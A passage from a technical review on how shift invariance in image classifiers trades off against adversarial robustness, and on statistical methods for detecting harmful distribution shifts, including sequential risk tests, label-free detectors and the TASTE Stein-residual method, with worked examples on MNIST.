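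Singla and colleagues prove that an infinitely wide two-layer convolutional network with global average pooling also separates these two images by total brightness. In their experiments, real convolutional networks behaved similarly. The smallest change that made them misclassify an image was close to 1/√d, compared with about 1 for fully connected networks.

A shift-invariant classifier can have a larger margin than this. For example, a nonlinear classifier could add the brightest and darkest pixel values and check whether the sum is positive. This is invariant to shifts, and global max pooling can compute it. To fool it, an attacker would have to reduce the light dot to 0.5 and darken another pixel to −0.5, a total change of √(0.5² + 0.5²) ≈ 0.71 for any image size. The vulnerability in the example therefore comes from the particular invariant classifier that training produces.

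### Fully connected and convolutional networks under attack

Singla and colleagues trained both kinds of network on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST to see whether the effect occurs with real images. The convolutional networks had one convolutional layer, wrap-around padding and global average pooling, which made them fully invariant to wrap-around shifts. The fully connected networks had one to three hidden layers and gave the same answer after a random shift only 16 to 21% of the time.

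The two kinds of network had similar accuracy on unmodified images. When Singla and colleagues attacked them by changing pixel values, the fully connected networks were more robust, especially against larger changes.

These networks differ in more than shift invariance, so a second experiment on MNIST varied the invariance more gradually. Every network had 1,000 filters of 28×28 pixels. Without padding, each filter fits in only one position, which makes the network fully connected. Wrap-around padding lets the filters slide to more positions. Shift consistency was 18.06% without padding, 38.40% with a padding size of 20 and 97.80% with a padding size of 28. The networks with higher consistency were less robust to attack.

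Larger networks showed a similar pattern. AlexNet, an early network for classifying photographs, was less consistent under shifts than newer convolutional networks but lost accuracy more slowly as attacks grew stronger. AlexNet also differs from them in many other ways, so the comparison is weaker evidence than the padding experiment.

Singla and colleagues also found a case where the convolutional network was more robust. The table gives the average size of the smallest change that fooled each network on artificial data with 50 examples per class.

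| Data | Fully connected | Convolutional |
|---|---|---|
| Random patterns | 0.113 | 0.033 |
| Regular waves | 0.129 | 0.272 |

Shift invariance affects the two datasets differently because their images differ. A shifted wave is still a combination of a sine and a cosine of the same frequency, so shifting adds nothing new to a class that already contains both. The shifted copies of a random pattern, by contrast, vary in as many independent ways as the image has pixels. The invariant network must assign all of these copies to the same class, which can reduce the distance between classes.

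### Training for both kinds of robustness

In *Can we have it all?*, Kamath, Deshpande and colleagues looked for a similar conflict in networks trained on rotated and shifted images. As they gradually widened the range of random rotations or translations in training, the networks became more tolerant of those transformations but less robust to pixel attacks. This happened with both ordinary and group-convolutional networks, and the paper's supplement reports the same trend on MNIST. The average distance from a test image to the decision boundary also shrank as the range of rotations grew, which Singla and colleagues' account would predict.

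Conversely, training networks on attacked images (adversarial training) made them less tolerant of rotation and translation as the attacks grew stronger. This fits Engstrom and colleagues' finding that an MNIST network trained to resist pixel changes was unusually sensitive to translation.

*Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations* (2019) offers a possible explanation using a simple artificial task. In this task, one feature at a fixed position is strong enough to survive small changes in pixel values, and the others are weak. A classifier that relies on the strong feature can resist pixel attacks, but a shift of up to 3 pixels along each axis can move that feature to any of 49 positions and hide it among the others. The paper proves that robustness to pixel changes and robustness to shifts and rotations are nearly incompatible in this task.

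Kamath and colleagues prove a related limit, also for artificial data. In their data, a strong feature matches the class with probability p, and a small attack can reverse all the weak features. If a classifier's accuracy under attack is at least 1 − η, its accuracy on transformed inputs is at most ηp/(1 − p). With p = 0.8 and 90% accuracy under attack, the limit is 40%. But their proof gives the same limit for untransformed inputs, so the theorem doesn't show that invariance itself has a cost. The experiments are better evidence of such a cost.

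Kamath and colleagues also compared ways of training VGG-16 on CIFAR-10 to be robust to both adversarial attacks and rotations. The attacks could change each pixel by up to 8 of 255 brightness levels, and the random rotations could be by any angle.

| Training | Unmodified | Pixel attack | Random rotation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 92.89% | 0.05% | 33.99% |
| Rotated images | 85.00% | 0.00% | 83.78% |
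| Attacked images | 80.08% | 44.88% | 33.07% |
| Attacked, then rotated | 85.46% | 0.00% | 83.99% |
| Rotated, then attacked | 81.03% | 45.80% | 33.19% |
| Rotated and attacked together | 54.60% | 32.79% | 53.69% |
| Rotated, then gradually harder combinations | 66.58% | 37.16% | 63.04% |

When the network trained on one kind of change after the other, it lost the robustness from the first stage. Combining the changes from the start gave it some of both kinds of robustness but greatly reduced accuracy on unmodified images. The last method widened the rotations from 120 to 180 degrees in either direction while strengthening the attacks. It did better on all three measures but remained well below the best result for each kind of robustness.

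The table shows the conflict mainly when training combines both changes. The standard network already failed almost completely under this attack, so training on rotated images could hardly make it worse. Training on attacked images also barely changed accuracy under rotation.

A later study found that equivariance can improve resistance to pixel attacks. In *Bridging Symmetry and Robustness*, Wang, Uddin and colleagues (2025) added layers equivariant to rotation and scaling to ordinary convolutional networks. On CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, these networks were more accurate under two standard pixel attacks, without adversarial training. The best design ran ordinary and equivariant layers side by side and combined their features.

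Their theoretical explanation is less convincing than the experiments. One theorem shows that, under certain conditions, an equivariant network is equally sensitive to pixel changes at every rotation of an image, but that sensitivity could still be as high as an ordinary network's.

The results of Wang and colleagues do not necessarily contradict the earlier ones. Singla and colleagues studied networks whose final output is invariant to shifts, and Kamath and colleagues widened the range of transformations in training. Wang and colleagues instead added equivariant features alongside ordinary ones, which does not require the network to discard position or orientation. The loss of adversarial robustness may therefore come from making the final output invariant, and equivariant layers alone may not cause it.

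## Deciding whether a shift is harmful by tracking a model's errors

In the experiments so far, the researchers knew which transformation they had applied and could check every answer. Someone who runs a digit classifier in practice receives images a few at a time and may not know whether anything about them has changed. They can test whether the new images differ from the old ones, or track how often the classifier is wrong. The two methods can give different results, because moving a digit changes many of the image's pixels even when the network still recognises it.

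### Tests that detect any change

*Failing Loudly* (Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton, 2019) compares ways of detecting that a set of images has changed. Each is a two-sample test, which takes original and new images and calculates the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if both sets came from the same distribution. If this probability, the p-value, is below a threshold such as 5%, the test flags a shift.

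An MNIST image has 784 pixel values, so most of the methods first reduce each image to a few numbers. The best one overall used the outputs of a classifier trained on the original images, which are ten probabilities per image. For each of the ten, it finds the largest gap between the two samples,

Z = max_z |F_p(z) − F_q(z)|,

where F_p(z) is the share of original images with a value of at most z, and F_q(z) is the same share for the new images. Making ten comparisons increases the risk of a large gap by chance, so each one uses a threshold of 0.5% instead of 5%.

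Rabanser and colleagues altered MNIST and CIFAR-10 images with random combinations of rotation, translation and zoom, so their results do not separate the effects of translation and rotation. The table shows how often the best method detected the change, averaged over both datasets and over tests that altered 10%, 50% or all of the new images.

| Largest rotation and shift | 100 images | 1,000 images | 10,000 images |
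|---|---|---|---|
| 10 degrees, 5% of the image width | 30% | 70% | 93% |
| 40 degrees, 20% | 67% | 90% | 100% |
| 90 degrees, 40% | 70% | 97% | 100% |

With more images, the test can detect smaller changes. Given enough data, it will flag almost any real difference, including harmless ones.

The tests also flagged the standard division of MNIST into training and test images. Many of the most unusual images were 6s, which lean slightly further to the right in the training set and are more open in the test set. When Rabanser and colleagues compared the two groups of 6s pixel by pixel, the p-value was 2.7 × 10⁻¹⁰, below the threshold of about 6 × 10⁻⁵. The difference is hard to see and did not harm the classifier, but a monitoring system that looked only for change would have raised an alarm.

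The same happened with COIL-100, a collection of photographs of 100 objects seen from all sides. With half of the viewing angles as the original data and the other half as the new data, the tests detected the difference, but the classifier's accuracy did not fall.

Rabanser and colleagues also proposed a way to judge whether a change is harmful. They trained a second network to tell new images from original ones, took the images it most confidently identified as new, and checked the classifier's answers on those. This needs labels for only a small fraction of the images. But if only a tenth of the new images have changed, the selected images will mostly come from that tenth, so the check may overstate the overall loss of accuracy.

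*Beyond Marginal Monitoring* (Pullu, Arslan and colleagues, 2026) repeated three of the tests, though not the one based on classifier outputs. Its detection rates differed from the originals by 3 to 5 percentage points on average. When all of the new images were rotated, shifted and zoomed, two of the three tests typically detected the change with 200 images. When half of the images were altered, the same two tests needed 500. When a tenth of them were altered, none of the tests typically detected the change at any sample size.

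Tests for change can also miss harmful shifts. When Pullu and colleagues tried an adversarial attack on CIFAR-10, with 1,000 images per test, two of the tests never detected it and the third detected it 7% of the time. In the original study, the method based on classifier outputs detected adversarial images in 83% of tests of that size across both datasets, presumably because the attack changes the outputs much more than the pixels.

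Whether a test detects a translation also depends on what it compares. A test on raw pixels would detect a large translation whatever the network, but a test on the outputs of a perfectly translation-invariant network would not, because those outputs stay the same. Most networks are only partly invariant, so their outputs can change noticeably while their predicted digits remain correct. With enough images, a test on the outputs would then detect a harmless shift.

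### Testing for a rise in the error rate

Podkopaev and Ramdas test for harm directly. Their null hypothesis, which the test assumes until the data contradict it, is that the shift is benign:

H₀: R_T ≤ R_S + ε.

Here, R_S is the risk on the source distribution (the original data), R_T is the risk on the target distribution (the new data), and ε is the tolerance. Nobody knows either risk exactly, so the test uses a cautious estimate of each:

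1. Before deployment, run the network on labelled images that it has not trained on and calculate an upper bound U on the source risk. The probability that the true risk is higher than U must be at most δ_S.
2. As new images arrive, compare the network's answers with the true labels and update a lower bound L_t on the target risk. The probability that L_t is ever higher than the true risk, at any time t, must be at most δ_T.
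3. Raise an alarm as soon as L_t > U + ε.

If the shift is benign and both bounds are correct, then

L_t ≤ R_T ≤ R_S + ε ≤ U + ε,

and there is no alarm. A false alarm therefore requires at least one bound to be wrong, which has a probability of at most δ_S + δ_T. With 2.5% for each, the chance of ever raising a false alarm is at most 5%, however long the monitoring lasts.

This guarantee holds for any kind of shift, as long as the images are independent and the loss has a fixed maximum. The user can also test for a relative increase in risk, or set a fixed limit such as 80% accuracy.

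### Why repeated checking does not add false alarms

An ordinary confidence bound is valid for a single check at a sample size chosen in advance. Checking again after every batch gives it more chances to be wrong. Podkopaev and Ramdas showed this on simulated data, using a standard lower bound designed to fail 10% of the time. The bound kept to that rate when they checked it once, but when they recalculated it as data accumulated, the share of runs in which it had failed at least once soon exceeded 10%.

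One remedy is to divide the allowed 10% among the checks, for example 5% for the first, 2.5% for the second and so on. This keeps the total below 10%, but it doesn't account for successive checks using mostly the same data. The resulting bound is much lower than necessary, so the test takes longer to detect real harm.

Podkopaev and Ramdas instead use bounds that hold at all times at once. One way to construct them is to imagine a gambler who bets that the network's error rate is higher than some value m. The gambler starts with a wealth of 1, and each new image multiplies it by

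1 + λ(Z − m),

where Z is 1 if the network is wrong and 0 if it is right. The gambler chooses the size of the bet, λ, before seeing the result. If the true error rate is m, the game is fair and the expected wealth stays at 1. If the error rate is lower, the gambler loses on average.

In a fair game, a gambler who starts with 1 has at most a 1 in 40 chance of ever reaching 40. If the chance were higher, the gambler could plan to stop at 40 and profit on average, so the game would not be fair. This rule, called Ville's inequality, covers the whole game, so the 1 in 40 limit on false alarms holds however often the wealth is checked. With δ_T = 2.5%, a wealth of 1/δ_T = 40 is enough evidence to conclude that the error rate is above m. The lower bound L_t is the value below which the gambler has already reached 40 against every m.

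### A worked example of the test

Suppose a network makes 7 errors on 1,000 held-out digits. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard formula for such bounds, gives

U = 0.007 + √(ln(1/0.025) / (2 × 1,000)) ≈ 0.007 + 0.043 = 0.050.

With a tolerance of 10 percentage points, the alarm threshold is an error rate of 15%. If the gambler bets λ = 1 every time, each error multiplies the wealth by 1.85 and each correct answer multiplies it by 0.85. The table compares a harmful shift, with 40% errors, to a benign one, with 10%.

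| Digits checked | Wealth at 40% errors | Lower bound at 40% errors | Wealth at 10% errors | Lower bound at 10% errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4.4 | 0% | 0.43 | 0% |
| 20 | 19.5 | 11.0% | 0.18 | 0% |
| 30 | 86.2 | 17.7% | 0.08 | 0% |

Under the harmful shift, the wealth has passed 40 and the lower bound has passed 15% by the thirtieth digit, so the test raises an alarm. The wealth shrinks under the benign shift.

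Smaller increases in the error rate take longer to detect. If the new error rate were 20%, bets of λ = 1 would be too large and the wealth would usually shrink. With λ = 0.4, the wealth would take about 400 digits to reach 40. Practical versions of the method adjust the bet based on the errors seen so far.

The threshold also depends on how much source data is held out. In the example, uncertainty about the source risk adds 4.3 percentage points to the threshold. With 10,000 held-out digits, it would add only 1.4. Podkopaev and Ramdas also use bounds that are tighter than Hoeffding's when the losses vary little, as they do when errors are rare. In their simulations, tighter bounds detected harmful shifts more often and with fewer examples.

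### Shifts that begin late or develop slowly

The error rate may change while the test is running, so Podkopaev and Ramdas also define a running risk, the average risk over all images since monitoring began. The betting bound assumes a constant error rate, so for the running risk they use a bound that allows the rate to vary.

A running average responds slowly if the shift begins late. Suppose a network classifies 1,000 ordinary digits with a 1% error rate, then translated digits with a 44% error rate. The running error rate would exceed 11% only after about 300 translated digits, and the lower bound would take longer.

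A possible solution is to start a new test at every time step and raise an alarm when any of them does. This weakens the guarantee, because with so many tests a false alarm will probably happen eventually. The average time before the first false alarm is at least 1/δ steps, where δ is the false-alarm probability of each test. For δ = 5% this bound is only 20 steps, so a system that runs for a long time needs a much smaller δ.

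Podkopaev and Ramdas compared their approach with conformal test martingales, which also monitor data continuously but test for any change in the distribution. In simulations, the martingales failed to detect a harmful shift that was present from the start, because the distribution did not change after that. They also responded in much the same way to slow benign and slow harmful drift, even though their scores used the true labels.

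### The MNIST-C experiment

Podkopaev and Ramdas applied their test to MNIST-C, the set of corrupted digits described earlier. Their network had two convolutional layers with 3×3 filters, each followed by max pooling, then a flattening layer and a hidden layer of 128 units. They trained it on clean digits.

They then gave the network clean or corrupted digits in batches of 50 and tested whether its error rate had risen by more than 10 percentage points. They ran the test 50 times for each type of image. The corruptions they show are motion blur, translate and zigzag, which draws a jagged line over the digit. Only translate was consistently harmful, although Podkopaev and Ramdas note that it is arguably the least harmful of the three to a person.

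The result also held for five networks trained in the same way, each tested on 25 random orderings of the images. It is therefore unlikely to be an accident of one training run. But all five networks had the same architecture and learned from the same centred digits, so the experiment does not show how a network with global pooling or augmented training images would perform.

The flattened head probably explains much of the failure, since it learned its weights from centred digits. Mu and Gilmer's plain network, also trained only on clean MNIST, misclassified about 44% of images under the same corruption. At that rate, the betting test in the example above would almost certainly raise an alarm within the first batch of 50.

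The experiment does not compare translation with rotation, because the rotate corruption is not among those shown. In Mu and Gilmer's results, the network's error rate rose by about 5.5 percentage points on rotated digits, so as a rough guess, rotation would be benign with a tolerance of 10 points and harmful with a tolerance of 5.

Motion blur and zigzag may still have been harmful, even though the test did not consistently raise an alarm for them. The test limits the chance of a false alarm but not the chance of missing a harmful shift, and it can need many images to detect an increase in error only slightly above the tolerance.

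Whether a shift is harmful also depends on what counts as an error. In a second experiment, on CIFAR-10 photographs with added fog, the classifier gave a set of possible labels for each image, and this counted as an error only if the set left out the true label. With a tolerance of 5 percentage points, only the thickest of three levels of fog was consistently harmful. Fog did less harm when Podkopaev and Ramdas made the classifier give larger sets.

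### Estimating errors without labels

The main limit of this approach is that it needs true labels for at least some of the new images, though they can arrive late. An MNIST-C experiment already has these labels because every image is a corrupted copy of a labelled digit. In a real system for reading forms, a person would have to check a sample of the answers.

In *Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels*, Amoukou, Bewley and colleagues (2024) use a second model, instead of labels, to estimate the first model's error from the input alone. Such estimates are often poor, so they use them only to separate high-error inputs from the rest. They use labelled source data to choose a cut-off that catches as many high-error inputs as possible while keeping the share of false flags below a limit, such as 20%. They then track the proportion of new inputs whose estimated error is above the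 cut-off and raise an alarm when this proportion has clearly risen by more than the tolerance.

In tests on tabular data, such as house prices and bicycle rentals, the second model explained less than 30% of the variation in the errors. Even so, after simulated shifts, the share of false alarms was almost always below 25%, but reached 40% in some cases.

The guarantee against false alarms depends on the assumption that inputs the second model flags despite their low error do not become more common, on average, than they were in the source data. Amoukou and colleagues found only small violations in realistic settings and argue that a large one would require a shift aimed at exactly those inputs.

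Translation could make the second model's error estimates unreliable. Suppose the digit classifier uses global pooling and still classifies moved digits correctly, but the second model has a flattened head and was trained on centred digits. The second model might then flag many moved digits as likely errors and cause a false alarm. If it instead gave moved digits low error estimates, it could miss a translation that did reduce the classifier's accuracy.

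### Combining a few labels with many guesses

Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, avoid this assumption by keeping a small number of true labels. A separate model guesses labels for all the images, and the method uses the true labels to correct for its mistakes. In its simplest form, the estimate is

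error rate ≈ A_unlabelled + (E_labelled − A_labelled).

A is the apparent error rate, which treats the guessed labels as correct, and E is the true error rate. Suppose the classifier disagrees with the guesses on 30% of the unlabelled digits. On the labelled digits, it disagrees with the guesses 34% of the time but is wrong 40% of the time. The estimated error rate is then 30% + (40% − 34%) = 36%.

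If the labelled and unlabelled images come from the same distribution, the two apparent rates cancel out on average, which leaves the real error rate. The false-alarm guarantee therefore holds however bad the guesses are. Good guesses make the estimate less variable, so the lower bound rises sooner. The method can give the guesses less weight when they are unhelpful, provided it sets the weight using only earlier data.

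Zhang and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10 photographs with gradually increasing noise, using one labelled and 15 unlabelled images at each step. The true risk exceeded the tolerance at step 600. Their method raised an alarm at about step 760, and Podkopaev and Ramdas's method, which used only the labelled images, did so at about step 800, so the guessed labels shortened the delay by about a fifth. A method that used no labels raised no alarm in the experiment. Zhang and colleagues allowed a false-alarm probability of 25%, and a stricter limit would lengthen the delays.

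### Why detectors without labels still raise needless alarms

Nguyen, Bergström and colleagues (2026), in *When to Trust a PFN*, tested 15 existing detectors on 14 datasets, using classifiers for tabular data. They counted a shift as benign if it lowered accuracy by no more than 4.8 percentage points. On one dataset of people's incomes, the classifier's accuracy rose by 9.4 points after the shift, yet 12 of the 15 detectors, including the classifier-output method that had done best in *Failing Loudly*, raised an alarm almost every time.

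Nguyen and colleagues propose a detector called CALD, which briefly retrains the last part of the classifier to contradict its earlier predictions on the new data while staying correct on some labelled source examples. These goals conflict when the new data resemble the source data, which keeps the loss on the labelled examples high. Both goals are easier to meet when the new data are different, so CALD raises an alarm if that loss is unusually low.

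CALD correctly raised no alarm on the income data, but it gave false alarms at least 92% of the time on two other benign shifts, one of which had also improved accuracy. Nguyen and colleagues chose CALD's learning rate for these tests using data they knew had shifted, which someone monitoring an unknown shift could not do. They report that a fixed learning rate performed about as well on average.

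They also prove that false alarms of this kind are hard to avoid. A shift changes accuracy only if it changes how many inputs fall where the model makes mistakes. A detector that compares features without labels also responds to changes elsewhere.

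## Detecting harmful shifts from the model's sensitivity: the TASTE experiment

Detectors that work without labels raise needless alarms when they respond to changes that don't affect the model's answers. Kozyra and Reinert designed TASTE, short for "task-aware Stein operators", to avoid this by weighting each change in the data by how strongly the model's output depends on it. TASTE uses only the classifier's derivatives and an estimate of what typical training images look like, so it needs no labels for the new images and no retraining.

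### The residual

For each image x, TASTE calculates a number called the Stein residual:

r(x) = Δf(x) + ∇log p(x) · ∇f(x).

Here f(x) is one output of the model, such as the probability a classifier gives to its predicted digit. The density p(x) of the training data is high for common kinds of image and low for unusual ones. The formula has three ingredients:

- The gradient, ∇f(x), lists how fast the output changes as each pixel gets brighter.
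- The Laplacian, Δf(x), adds up the second derivatives, one per pixel. It measures how quickly those rates of change themselves change.
- The score function, ∇log p(x), points in the direction in which the image becomes more typical fastest.

The dot means multiplying the two lists pixel by pixel and adding up the products. The second term is therefore positive if making the image slightly more typical would raise the output, and negative if doing so would lower it.

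For example, suppose a model has a single input and its training data follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. The score function is then −x, which points towards 0, where the density is highest. For the model f(x) = x², the gradient is 2x and the Laplacian is 2, so r(x) = 2 − 2x². The average of x² on the training data is 1, so the average residual is 0. If the mean of the data shifts to 3 and the variance stays the same, the average of x² rises to 10 and the average residual falls to −18.

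### Why the residual averages to zero on training data

The average is zero for any smooth model, not just this one. With one input, the product rule gives

(p f′)′ = p f″ + p′ f′.

Since (log p)′ = p′/p, dividing both sides by p turns the right side into the residual:

r = (p f′)′ / p.

To average the residual over the training data, multiply it by p and integrate. The p cancels, leaving

∫ (p f′)′ dx,

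which is the value of p f′ at the far right minus its value at the far left. Both are zero as long as the density fades out faster than the model's slope grows. The same argument works for images, with one derivative per pixel.

Statisticians call this result Stein's identity. Earlier tests based on it search through many functions f to find any difference between two distributions. Kozyra and Reinert instead use the deployed model as f, so that the test result depends on how a shift interacts with that model.

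### Which changes affect the average

Let q be the density of the new data and S the average residual on them. Stein's identity also holds for q if the formula uses the score function of q:

E_q[Δf + ∇log q · ∇f] = 0,

where E_q means the average over the new data. Subtracting this zero from S cancels the Laplacian and leaves

S = E_q[(∇log p − ∇log q) · ∇f] = −E_q[∇f · ∇log(q/p)].

The vector ∇log(q/p) points towards inputs that have become more common relative to the training data. If it is perpendicular to the model's gradient, their dot product is zero, and the change contributes nothing to S, however large it is. A small change can contribute a lot if it points in a direction where the model's output changes quickly.

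In the example with f(x) = x², moving the mean to 3 gives ∇log(q/p) = 3 everywhere. The formula becomes −E_q[2x · 3] = −6 × 3 = −18, which agrees with the direct calculation.

Kozyra and Reinert prove that, for slight shifts, S is roughly proportional to the strength of the shift. However, positive and negative contributions to S can cancel. If the mean of the data in the example moves to 0.6 and the standard deviation shrinks to 0.8, the average of x² is still 0.36 + 0.64 = 1, so S is zero even though the distribution has changed.

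### The two-dimensional example

Kozyra and Reinert first tested TASTE on points in a plane. They drew training points from a normal distribution centred on the origin and trained a small network to predict y = x₂ − x₁. They then moved the distribution 10 units in different directions and drew 1,000 test points for each direction.

For the exact function x₂ − x₁, the gradient is (−1, 1), the Laplacian is zero and the score function is (−x₁, −x₂). The residual is therefore x₁ − x₂, and its average depends only on the new centre.

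| Direction of the move | New centre | Change in average output | Average residual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up and right | (7.1, 7.1) | 0 | 0 |
| Up | (0, 10) | +10 | −10 |
| Up and left | (−7.1, 7.1) | +14.1 | −14.1 |
| Down and right | (7.1, −7.1) | −14.1 | +14.1 |

All four centres are equally far from the origin, so the new points are equally unusual, and a detector based only on the training density could not tell these moves apart. In the experiment, the network's average residual was largest in the same directions as its prediction error and did not change with moves that left the correct answer the same.

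However, the match between the residual and the error depends on the network being imperfect. A model that had learned x₂ − x₁ exactly would make no errors in any direction, but its average residual would still have a magnitude of 14.1 for two of the moves. The small network made errors because it had to extrapolate far beyond its training points. The residual measures how a shift interacts with the model's sensitivity, so a large residual is often a sign of errors but does not prove them.

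The example also shows why the method uses second derivatives. A simpler Stein formula, ∇f + f∇log p, needs only first derivatives and gives one number per input. In the plane, the sum of these numbers averages 100 cos 2θ, where θ is the angle of the move from the horizontal axis. This average is zero for a move up and left, at 135 degrees, even though the output changes most in that direction.

### Correcting for an imperfect score function

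Nobody knows the exact density of MNIST images, so a second network estimates the score function. Kozyra and Reinert train it by denoising score matching. They add random noise to training images, and the network learns to predict the direction from each noisy image back to the clean one.

When the score function is estimated, the average residual on the training data is usually not exactly zero. The correction is to calculate this average on held-out training images and subtract it from every later residual. If the data have not changed, the corrected average is zero, apart from sampling error, even if the score network is poor.

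The correction does not remove all the error once the data shift. For example, suppose the model is f(x) = x and the training data have mean 0, variance 1 and true score function −x, but the network has learned 0.5 − 0.8x. The average residual on the training data is 0.5, and subtracting it leaves −0.8x. If the data then move to a mean of 10, the corrected average is −8, whereas the exact score function would give −10. Kozyra and Reinert prove an upper limit on this error. The limit is lower for more accurate score networks but rises with the model's gradient and with the difference between the new and old densities.

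### Second derivatives of a network

A 64×64 image has 4,096 pixels, so calculating the Laplacian exactly requires 4,096 second derivatives. Hutchinson's method estimates their sum from a few random directions. Each direction randomly assigns +1 or −1 to every pixel, and the method measures the output's second derivative along that direction. The average of these measurements over all such directions equals the Laplacian. Kozyra and Reinert used five directions for MNIST.

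ReLU networks also pose a problem because Stein's identity assumes a smooth function. The graph of ReLU is two straight lines that meet at zero, so its second derivative is zero everywhere except at the kink, where it does not exist. For f(x) = ReLU(x) and the same training data, the residual is −x when x is positive and 0 otherwise. Its average is about −0.40 instead of 0 because the calculation omits the change of slope at the kink. The baseline correction removes this error on the training data, but the omitted amount can change when the data shift.

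The softmax function that turns a classifier's final scores into probabilities is smooth. Kozyra and Reinert explain that in networks built from ReLU and pooling, all the calculated curvature comes from this last step.

On rotated MNIST digits, TASTE worked better with more accurate estimates of the Laplacian. On CIFAR-10, leaving the Laplacian out made almost no difference, because the score network's outputs were so large that the second term of the residual dominated.

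### The MNIST experiment

For MNIST, Kozyra and Reinert placed the digits on a blank 64×64 canvas before training and testing. The classifier had five convolutional layers with 3×3 filters and ReLU, producing 64, 192, 384, 256 and 256 feature maps. Average pooling reduced the maps from 64×64 to 32×32 and then to 16×16. Global average pooling and three fully connected layers then produced ten class scores.

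The score network was smaller, with four convolutional layers of 3×3 filters that produced 32, 64, 64 and 1 feature maps. Every layer kept the full 64×64 size, so the output had one value for each pixel, as a score function requires.

Each test set contained either translated or rotated digits. The translations were random, up to a maximum that increased in steps of 2 pixels, and the rotations ranged from −90 to 72 degrees in steps of 18. The experimenters recorded the classifier's accuracy and the average corrected residual for each test set.

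Accuracy did not change under translation, and the residual stayed near zero. As the rotation angle grew, accuracy fell and the residual rose. Scores based on how likely an image was under the training density did not distinguish translation from rotation.

TASTE can also show which pixels contribute most to the residual, because the formula is a sum over pixels. In Kozyra and Reinert's examples, neither the original nor the translated digits produced a strong signal anywhere in the image.

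In another test, they replaced up to 20% of the digits with clothing images from Fashion-MNIST. The average residual grew in magnitude as the share of clothing increased. Individual residuals were mostly close to zero for digits but varied widely for clothing, so even a single image could give evidence of a change.

### Why the residual could hardly change under translation

The design of the two networks almost guarantees the flat residual, whatever the training data contain, because convolution is equivariant to translation. The residual is therefore weak evidence that TASTE can identify a harmless shift. Kozyra and Reinert do not make this argument.

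Let T be a translation that keeps the digit well inside the canvas, and suppose the classifier is fully invariant, so that f(Tx) = f(x). Moving the digit then moves the gradient with it and leaves the Laplacian unchanged:

∇f(Tx) = T∇f(x) and Δf(Tx) = Δf(x).

The score network, which I'll write as s, is convolutional and has no downsampling. Its output also moves with the digit, so s(Tx) = Ts(x). The residual of the translated image is therefore

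r(Tx) = Δf(Tx) + s(Tx) · ∇f(Tx)

= Δf(x) + Ts(x) · T∇f(x)

= Δf(x) + s(x) · ∇f(x)

= r(x).

The third line holds because moving two lists of pixel values in the same way does not change their dot product. This is true for every image, even in untrained networks, and accuracy cannot change either.

MNIST digits are centred, so an off-centre digit is very unusual, and the true score function would not simply shift with it. A convolutional score network cannot represent the difference between centred and off-centre digits except near the borders, so it treats a digit as equally typical in any position, much as if it had been trained on digits all over the canvas.

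### What a different score function would do

An example with two-pixel images shows how much this matters. In the training images, the left pixel has a mean of 10, the right pixel has a mean of 0, and both have a variance of 1. A wrap-around translation swaps the two pixels. The table compares two models, one that ignores position and one that depends on it. The equivariant score function is correct for the training images and moves with the bright pixel.

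| Model | Average output before | Average output after | Average residual after, true score function | Average residual after, equivariant score function |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x₁² + x₂² | 102 | 102 | −200 | 0 |
| x₁ | 10 | 0 | 10 | 0 |

The first model gives the same output for an image and its translated copy, so the shift is harmless. The true score function still produces a large residual. The second model's output changes completely, but the equivariant score function produces an average residual of zero.

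The zero in the second row is expected. If a score network is equivariant and accurate on centred digits, it is also accurate for the distribution of translated digits. By Stein's identity for that distribution, the average residual is then zero for any smooth classifier, including one that misclassifies most translated digits.

This suggests that TASTE with a convolutional score network could miss the harmful translations that Podkopaev and Ramdas found. The argument does not depend on the classifier, so it applies even though theirs has a flattened head. However, score networks are only approximately accurate, and the one used for MNIST bases each output value on a patch of 9×9 pixels. Its errors could leave some signal when the classifier is sensitive to position. Individual residuals could also change even if their average did not. Running TASTE on a classifier with a flattened head would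 show whether the method detects the loss of accuracy from translation.

The rotation results are more informative because neither network is equivariant to rotation, so the residual could change. It rose as accuracy fell, which is what a useful detector should do. But the experiment included only a classifier that rotation harmed. Keeping the same score network and replacing the classifier with a rotation-invariant one would show whether the residual also rises under harmless rotations. If it did, it would be responding to unusual images even when the predictions stayed the same.

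### Digits outside the training distribution

The theory also assumes that the training data have some density wherever the new data lie. Otherwise the ratio q/p involves division by zero. This assumption is doubtful when the training digits are centred, because a digit near the edge of a 64×64 canvas is unlike anything in the training set, as is a 7 turned on its side.

Adding noise, as denoising score matching does, gives every image a nonzero density, but that density can still be extremely small. If a digit with 100 white pixels moves far enough that it no longer overlaps its old position, 200 pixels change by the full range from 0 to 1. With a noise standard deviation of 0.1, the density around the original image is lower at the shifted image than at the original by a factor of about e^10,000.

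The score network was trained on almost no such images, so its output there depends on how its architecture extrapolates. A convolutional network repeats what it learned in the centre, while a fully connected one might give very different values. The bound on the error from an imperfect score function doesn't help here either, because it grows with the difference between the densities.

### Whether the large canvas rules out border effects

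The argument for a constant residual assumes that the borders have no effect. Whether this is true depends on the receptive field of the classifier's final convolutional layer. If average pooling follows each of the first two convolutions, the receptive field grows as follows.

| After | Width of the receptive field | Distance between neighbouring positions |
|---|---|---|
| First convolution | 3 pixels | 1 pixel |
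| First pooling | 4 pixels | 2 pixels |
| Second convolution | 8 pixels | 2 pixels |
| Second pooling | 10 pixels | 4 pixels |
| Third convolution | 18 pixels | 4 pixels |
| Fourth convolution | 26 pixels | 4 pixels |
| Fifth convolution | 34 pixels | 4 pixels |

A full-sized digit in the centre has about 22 blank pixels on each side, so a receptive field of 34 pixels can include both ink and layer padding. In the final 16×16 maps, such a digit can influence 14 of the 16 columns and the padding can influence the outer four on each side, so the two regions overlap even before the digit moves. After the digit shifts by 8 pixels, part of the area it could influence lies outside the map, and the global average leaves out those responses.

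The canvas therefore prevents clipping but does not rule out border effects. These effects are probably weak for moderate shifts, since the outermost positions cover only the edge of the digit and the padding matches the black background in the first layer. The score network is less affected because its receptive field extends only 4 pixels from each position.

Downsampling also makes the invariance inexact. The classifier has a total stride of 4, so only one translation in 16 is a multiple of the stride both horizontally and vertically. The accuracy curve is flat, so neither effect did noticeable harm over the range tested, though the architecture alone does not guarantee this.

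### Results on photographs

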